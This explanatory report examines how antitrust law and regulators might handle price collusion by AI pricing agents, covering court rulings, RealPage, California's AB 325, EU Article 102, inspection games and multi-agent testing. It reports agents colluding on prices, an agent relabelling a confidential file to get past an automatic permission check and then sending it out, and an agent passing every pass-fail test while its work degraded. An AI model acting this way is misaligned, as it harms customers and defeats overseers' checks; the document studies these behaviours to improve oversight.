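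In July 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this test to pricing software in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* Hotel guests allege that Atlantic City casino-hotels fixed their room rates through Rainmaker, a program sold by Cendyn. According to their complaint, each hotel gave the program its current, non-public prices and occupancy, the program used the combined data to recommend rates, and the hotels accepted the recommendations 90% of the time.

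The guests also say that the hotels' occupancy fell by 8% between 2017 and 2019 while their room revenue rose by about 22%. This is surprising because a hotel with empty rooms had a strong reason to cut its rates. Empty rooms also meant fewer gamblers, and in 2017 Atlantic City's casino-hotels got about 72% of their revenue from their casinos and only 11% from rooms.

A lower court had dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels, only each hotel's separate arrangement with Cendyn. The Third Circuit reversed, holding that the allegations together support an inference that the hotels agreed. The hotels had adopted the software over a span of 14 years, but the court gave this little weight, partly because a program that adapts to new data may begin to support collusion long after a firm installs it. The ruling lets the case continue but doesn't establish that anyone colluded.

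According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), this was the first federal appeals court to let such a claim survive a motion to dismiss. Less than a year earlier, the Ninth Circuit had upheld the dismissal of a similar case about Cendyn and Las Vegas hotels. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that a claim can proceed if competitors allegedly pooled non-public data through the software, but not if the software made its recommendations without such data.

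Pooled data was also central to the Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to competing landlords. In its *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the department describes a proposed settlement that would stop the software from using competitively sensitive information to set rents. National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit* lists the main terms:

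- The software may not use competitors' non-public data when it recommends a rent.
- RealPage may train its models on non-public data only if the data is at least 12 months old.
- The models may not estimate geographic effects for any area smaller than a state.
- RealPage must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices.

RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing (Rico, 2025, Associated Press). Several landlords in the same case settled separately, and a judge approved the agreement with one of them, Greystar, in March 2026 (Fowler, 2026, *Judge OKs Greystar Deal In DOJ's RealPage Price-Fixing Suit*).

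Under these terms, a landlord could offer a tenant a private discount without affecting the rents that RealPage recommends to rival landlords. This makes undercutting harder to detect and punish. But the terms don't stop landlords' agents from watching advertised rents, which may be enough to detect a price cut.

The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025), in force since January 2026, covers public data too. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any methodology used by two or more people that relies on competitor data to influence a price or another commercial term. The law prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy, and coercing someone to adopt its recommendations. Morgan Lewis' *California Clarifies Antitrust Pleading Standard* (2025) notes that an earlier draft would have banned pricing algorithms that rely on competitors' non-public data, even without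 conspiracy or coercion. The law firm Alston & Bird (2025) reports that a companion law raised the maximum criminal fine for companies to $6 million.

California also made it easier to bring a case. A complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible. It needn't contain facts that tend to rule out independent action. This matters for learning agents because a seller would attribute its high prices to independent learning. Plaintiffs could get far enough to demand the agents' instructions and logs, but they would still have to prove a conspiracy or coercion to win.

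### High prices without an agreement

European law goes further in one respect. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits the abuse of a dominant position, and several firms can hold such a position together without any agreement. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), published in September, give four conditions for collective dominance based on tacit coordination:

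- The firms can reach a common understanding, for example by following the market leader.
- They can see whether the others are keeping to it.
- Each expects that departing from it would bring a response that makes the departure unprofitable.
- Competitors and customers cannot upset the arrangement.

These conditions closely match the theory of repeated games. The European Commission doesn't require proof that a firm retaliated or threatened to, and accepts that a return to normal competition may be enough to deter a price cut. In the two-seller market, that return would mean the price falling from 5.5 to 4. The Commission also says that algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance, because they can help dissimilar firms coordinate and make rivals' conduct easier to observe.

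But holding a dominant position is legal, so the Commission must also show an abuse. The guidelines explain how to assess conduct that excludes competitors, such as pricing below cost to drive out a new seller. Two agents that keep their prices at 5.5 do not exclude competitors. Article 102 also covers excessive prices, but the guidelines don't set out a test for them. The Commission acknowledges that it has rarely used Article 102 against tacit coordination.

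Abuse under Article 102 is an objective concept, so the Commission generally doesn't have to show that a firm intended to distort competition. This suits cases involving AI agents because it avoids the problem of finding intent in a pricing program.

The table shows how each of these rules would treat two sellers whose separately developed agents watch only public prices, never communicate, and learn to charge 5.5:

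| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover these sellers? |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1 of the Sherman Act | An agreement | No, unless other evidence implies one |
| RealPage settlement | Applies only to RealPage | No |
| California's AB 325 | A shared algorithm, with conspiracy or coercion | No |
| Article 102 | A dominant position and an abuse | Possibly, if the price is an abuse in itself |

The answer under Article 102 also depends on why prices are high. If the agents would punish a price cut, the deterrence condition may be met. It would be hard to meet if they had not discovered that cutting prices is profitable, or if one agent set its prices at random and never reacted, as in the theorem about collusion without threats.

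If the two sellers used the same language model, their agents might count as a common pricing algorithm in California, because the definition covers any methodology that uses competitor data. A plaintiff would still need to show a conspiracy or coercion. That claim would be stronger if the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices, as they did in Anthropic's experiment. But the court in *Cornish-Adebiyi* didn't decide whether an agreement between two agents counts as an agreement between their operators.

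France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, has so far recommended fully enforcing current rules and starting with soft law, such as guidance, where something new is needed (*AI agents*, a summary of its opinion). The full *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) is advisory and does not prohibit anything. It reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026. Companies and others that the authority consulted warned that algorithmic collusion could occur if agents began to negotiate prices.

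### Enforcement as a game

A prohibition works only if breaking it doesn't pay. Suppose that a firm gains 20 by violating a rule and pays a fine of 100 if an inspector catches it. An inspection costs the agency 5, and catching a violation is worth 50 to it. If every inspection of a violating firm succeeds, the payoffs are:

| | Agency inspects | Agency doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm violates** | Firm −80, agency 45 | Firm 20, agency 0 |
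| **Firm complies** | Firm 0, agency −5 | Firm 0, agency 0 |

If the firm always complied, the agency would stop inspecting, and the firm would then start violating. If the firm always violated, the agency would always inspect, and the firm would stop violating. So in the only equilibrium, both act at random.

If the agency inspects with probability q, a violation earns the firm 20 − 100q on average. If the firm violates with probability v, an inspection earns the agency 50v − 5 on average. At equilibrium both amounts are zero, so the agency inspects 20% of the time and the firm violates 10% of the time.

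If the fine doubles to 200, the firm breaks even at an inspection rate of 10%, so the agency inspects half as often. The firm still violates 10% of the time, because its violation rate depends only on the agency's cost per inspection and the value the agency gets from a catch. Halving that cost or doubling that value would reduce the violation rate to 5%. A higher fine would therefore reduce violations if the agency's reward for a catch rose with it.

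Higher fines do help an agency that can commit to an inspection rate, because they make deterrence cheaper. If the agency inspects 21% of the time whatever the firm does, a violation costs the firm 1 on average, so the firm complies. These inspections cost the agency 1.05 per period. With a fine of 200, a rate of 11% is enough and costs 0.55.

Keeping the commitment is difficult, because an agency that inspects only compliant firms pays for every inspection and catches nobody. Without the commitment, the firm violates in 10% of periods, so spending 1.05 per period to prevent violations is worthwhile if each one does the public more than 10.5 in harm. A legislature could make the commitment believable by fixing the number of inspections in advance and having someone else choose the firms at random.

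Inspection errors also make deterrence more expensive. Suppose that an inspection detects only half of violations and wrongly accuses 10% of compliant firms. Each inspection then makes violating only 40 more expensive than complying, so the agency would have to inspect more than half the time to deter violations. Such errors are a concern for learned collusion, since a cartel can pass even a regret audit if the regulator doesn't know the sellers' costs.

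### When both sides learn

Nobody usually tells the agency and the firms the equilibrium rates, so they have to adjust by experience. Suppose that an agency oversees many firms with the payoffs above. Each month, it raises its inspection rate by one percentage point for every point by which last month's violation rate exceeded 10%, and lowers it in the same way when violations were below 10%. The firms see the new rate and reduce their violation rate by a quarter of a point for every point by which inspections exceed 20%, or raise it if inspections are below 20%. Starting from a violation rate of 15%, the rates develop like this:

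| Month | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 4 | 30% | 9% |
| 7 | 21% | 5% |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 13 | 18% | 15% |

The rates keep cycling, but over the first 12 months they average 20.1% and 9.8%, close to the equilibrium. An evaluator who compared months 4 and 10 would find three times as many inspections with almost the same violation rate, and might wrongly conclude that inspections have no effect.

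Deterring a firm's agent that learns only from its own results also takes a larger penalty than the equilibrium suggests. If the agency commits to inspecting 21% of the time, each violation brings a gain of 20 or a loss of 80, and the average loss is only 1. The agent would need about 6,600 violations before that average was twice its standard error, the usual measure of how much it varies by chance. At an inspection rate of 30%, the average loss is 10 and about 84 violations are enough.

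Agents learn faster from smaller, more frequent fines. With a fine of 40 and an inspection rate of 75%, the average loss is still 10, but about 12 violations are enough because the results vary less. But inspections cost 3.75 per period, compared with 1.5 at a rate of 30%.

Language models can read the rules instead of discovering them by trial and error, but this may not be enough to make them comply. The models in the *Institutional AI* experiment often incurred fines even though they had the penalties in writing. An agent also learns nothing from a fine if its operator pays the fine from another budget and rewards the agent for profit before fines. A regulator could require operators to subtract fines from the results their agents learn from.

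The agency's own agent could also undo the commitment. If it learned to maximise catches per inspection, it would cut inspections whenever firms complied. The agency could prevent this by fixing the overall inspection rate and letting the agent choose only where to inspect. It would still need to keep some inspections random, because violations would move to places the agent did not target, as in the tax-audit example.

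### Simulated regulators, developers and users

Researchers have also simulated regulation with a third group, the people who decide whether to trust AI products. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) takes its payoffs from an earlier evolutionary model, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through each group.

In this game, users choose whether to adopt a product, developers choose whether to follow the safety rules, and regulators choose whether to enforce them. A developer gains 4 if users adopt its product, loses 0.5 if it follows the rules, and loses 1.5 if a regulator punishes it. A regulator also gains 4 from adoption, for example through taxes on AI sales. It loses 0.5 by enforcing the rules in one version of the game and 5 in another. It loses a further 0.5 when it punishes a developer, but receives a reward for catching one that broke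 the rules.

If users adopt the product regardless, regulators and developers play the inspection game. For example, with cheap enforcement and a reward of 3, regulators would enforce the rules a third of the time at equilibrium, and developers would break them 20% of the time. A larger penalty for developers would again make regulators enforce the rules less often without changing how often developers break them.

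This changes under conditional trust, where users adopt a product only if the regulator has a reputation for enforcement. A lenient regulator then gets nothing, while a strict one gets 3.5 even if it never catches anybody. Public reputation can therefore give a regulator a reason to keep inspecting when it would otherwise have none. But at the higher cost of 5, enforcement costs the regulator more than it gains from adoption.

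Buscemi and colleagues had language models play users, developers and regulators. Without conditional trust, the earlier evolutionary model usually ended with users trusting the product, developers breaking the rules and regulators doing nothing. In the same setting, GPT-4o users usually chose not to trust, and GPT-4o regulators enforced more often as the reward for catching developers grew. With conditional trust, GPT-4o moved towards trust, enforcement and safe products in one-shot games, but Mistral Large showed little trust. The two language models therefore don't support a single recommendation, although the paper concludes overall that conditional trust may damage cooperation.

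This experiment is weak evidence about real regulation. The researchers chose the payoffs, each agent stood for a whole population, and the same model played every role within a game. Both models are now several generations old. Buscemi and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have responded to training data about real regulators and companies as well as to the payoffs. The experiment is more useful as a warning to governments that want language models to help draft or enforce rules, because changing the model changed the result.

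*Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) simulated small populations of honest, opportunistic and hostile agents under taxes, random audits and temporary suspensions. Total welfare was more than 40% lower under strict rules, and the interactions were no safer. However, the strict scenario also had different agents and payoffs from the baseline, so the rules may not account for the whole difference.

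In another test, agents were charged for the harm their interactions caused to others. Total welfare fell from 262 to −67. The interactions stayed just as harmful because the agents followed fixed scripts and couldn't adapt to the charges. A penalty can therefore look useless in a simulation only because the simulated agents can't respond to it.

### What a multi-agent test would contain

A regulator that can't easily punish learned collusion could require developers to test for it before deployment. Existing research suggests what this test should include for a pricing agent.

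The other sellers should include copies of the agent, agents built on other vendors' models, simple learning programs and a rival that keeps undercutting. One type of seller isn't enough, because what Tran and Yu's small models learned depended on their training partner. Some sellers should keep learning during the test, and the tester should train at least one to exploit the agent. The tester should also run the agent outside the group, for example against a fixed series of prices, to tell whether a bad result comes from the interaction.

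The test should run for at least several hundred periods, the time that language models have taken to reach high prices. The agent shouldn't know when the test will end, since threats of later punishment aren't credible when the last period is known. For example, if the tester ends the run with a probability of 0.2% after each period, runs last 500 periods on average. Near the end, the tester can force one seller to cut its price and see how the others respond.

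In a test, the agent should have the same incentives it will have in use. The tester should use the operator's actual instructions and reasonable alternatives, because the wording of instructions affected prices in Fish and colleagues' experiments. The tester should also vary details that shouldn't matter, such as the currency.

The measure of harm has to include people outside the game, such as customers. In the two-seller market, suppose the tested agent always charges 5 and its rival makes the best reply, 4.25. Customers' surplus is then 29.3 per period, compared with 36 when both sellers charge the competitive price of 4. The agent therefore costs customers 6.7 per period, even though its rival is still competing. A score based on the sellers' total profit would improve, because that profit rises from 36 to 38.1.

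A measure that only counts failures can also hide risk. Aiersilan and Savitt give each interaction a probability of being beneficial and average the chance of harm over all the interactions the system accepts. If three interactions have probabilities of 90%, 60% and 60%, a test that passes anything above 50% reports no failures, even though the average chance of harm is 30%. They also describe a companion case in which an agent that kept cutting its own costs passed every pass-or-fail test while the quality of its work declined.

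Detecting rare failures requires many test runs. If an agent colludes in 1% of runs, a test of 100 runs has a 37% chance of missing the collusion, and a test of 300 runs has about a 5% chance.

### Testing the rules as well as the models

The same agent can behave differently under different rules, so a regulator should also test the rules that a platform or operator will use. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) kept the task the same and varied only the rules. An agent had a confidential file and needed a specialist to work on it. An outside specialist was worth 10 points, and the value of handling the job internally fell from 10 to 2 across the test conditions. The agent could send the file outside only with approval, which reduced the outside specialist's value to 9, or in some cases after an authorised process had removed the sensitive content.

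Each set of rules had 384 runs:

| Rules | Violations | Tasks completed properly |
|---|---|---|
| No rule given | 12.0% | 86.5% |
| Short written rule | 7.0% | 90.9% |
| Detailed written rule | 0% | 95.1% |
| Detailed rule with the file's original permission | 1.8% | 93.5% |
| Automatic check of the file's current label | 5.7% | 93.2% |
| Automatic check of the file's original permission | 0% | 95.6% |

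The automatic check of the file's current label failed because some ordinary changes to the file also changed its label. In one run, the agent relabelled the file, which made sending it outside appear permitted, and then sent it. All 22 violations under this check happened in cases that allowed such changes, and the model DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of them.

Two sets of rules had no violations. Under the detailed written rule, the agents never tried to commit one. Under the check of the original permission, they tried in 51 runs and the system stopped them each time. In 44 of those runs, the agent then finished the job properly. A regulator should therefore ask for the number of attempts as well as violations, because attempts show what might happen if the check failed.

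A ban on using competitors' confidential data could have the same weakness. If software turned rivals' private rents into a "market index" and then checked only the index's label, it might treat the index as public. A reliable check would trace the data back to its source.

The evidence is limited because a single model made all the decisions in the file experiment, and a successful handover ended the run. X therefore tested rules for a workflow with several roles, but did not test how several learning agents would respond to each other. Most of the runs also used small or older models.

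### Certificates and their limits

A regulator could combine these tests into a certificate that agents need before making market decisions. Hartline's proposed ban on pricing algorithms without vanishing swap regret would work somewhat like this, and Huang and colleagues want certificates that show how cooperative an agent is. Each certificate would have to apply to a specific use, because a tendency to cooperate is welcome on a shared data service but harmful in a market. It would also have to cover the operator's instructions, the agent's tools and data, and the platform's rules, since each can change the result.

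Cost is an obvious objection. With six types of partner and two other sellers in each market, there are 21 possible line-ups. Running each one 300 times for 500 periods, with three sellers, takes about 9.5 million pricing decisions. At one cent each, that would cost about $95,000, and testing each extra set of instructions would cost the same again. A small shop could not afford this, but a large vendor could pay for one test and share the certificate with its customers, though only if they kept to the tested instructions.

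Agents also change after testing. If each monthly update has a 2% chance of introducing a harmful behaviour, there is about a 22% chance that at least one of the next 12 will do so. The certificate could expire whenever the developer changes the model or the operator changes the instructions. But even an agent whose model never changes can behave differently as its market history grows. The regulator would therefore also need to check agents in use, and would again face the inspection game and the problem of continuing to inspect when most checks find nothing.

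The partners in the test may not resemble those the agent will meet in real use. Suppose an agent colludes in 60% of two-seller markets when its rival is a copy of itself, and in 5% otherwise. If copies are one sixth of the test partners, the agent colludes in 14% of tests. If copies are 80% of its rivals in real use, it will collude in 49% of its markets. A certificate could cause this shift by making the model more popular, so the regulator would have to repeat the test as the model's market share grew.
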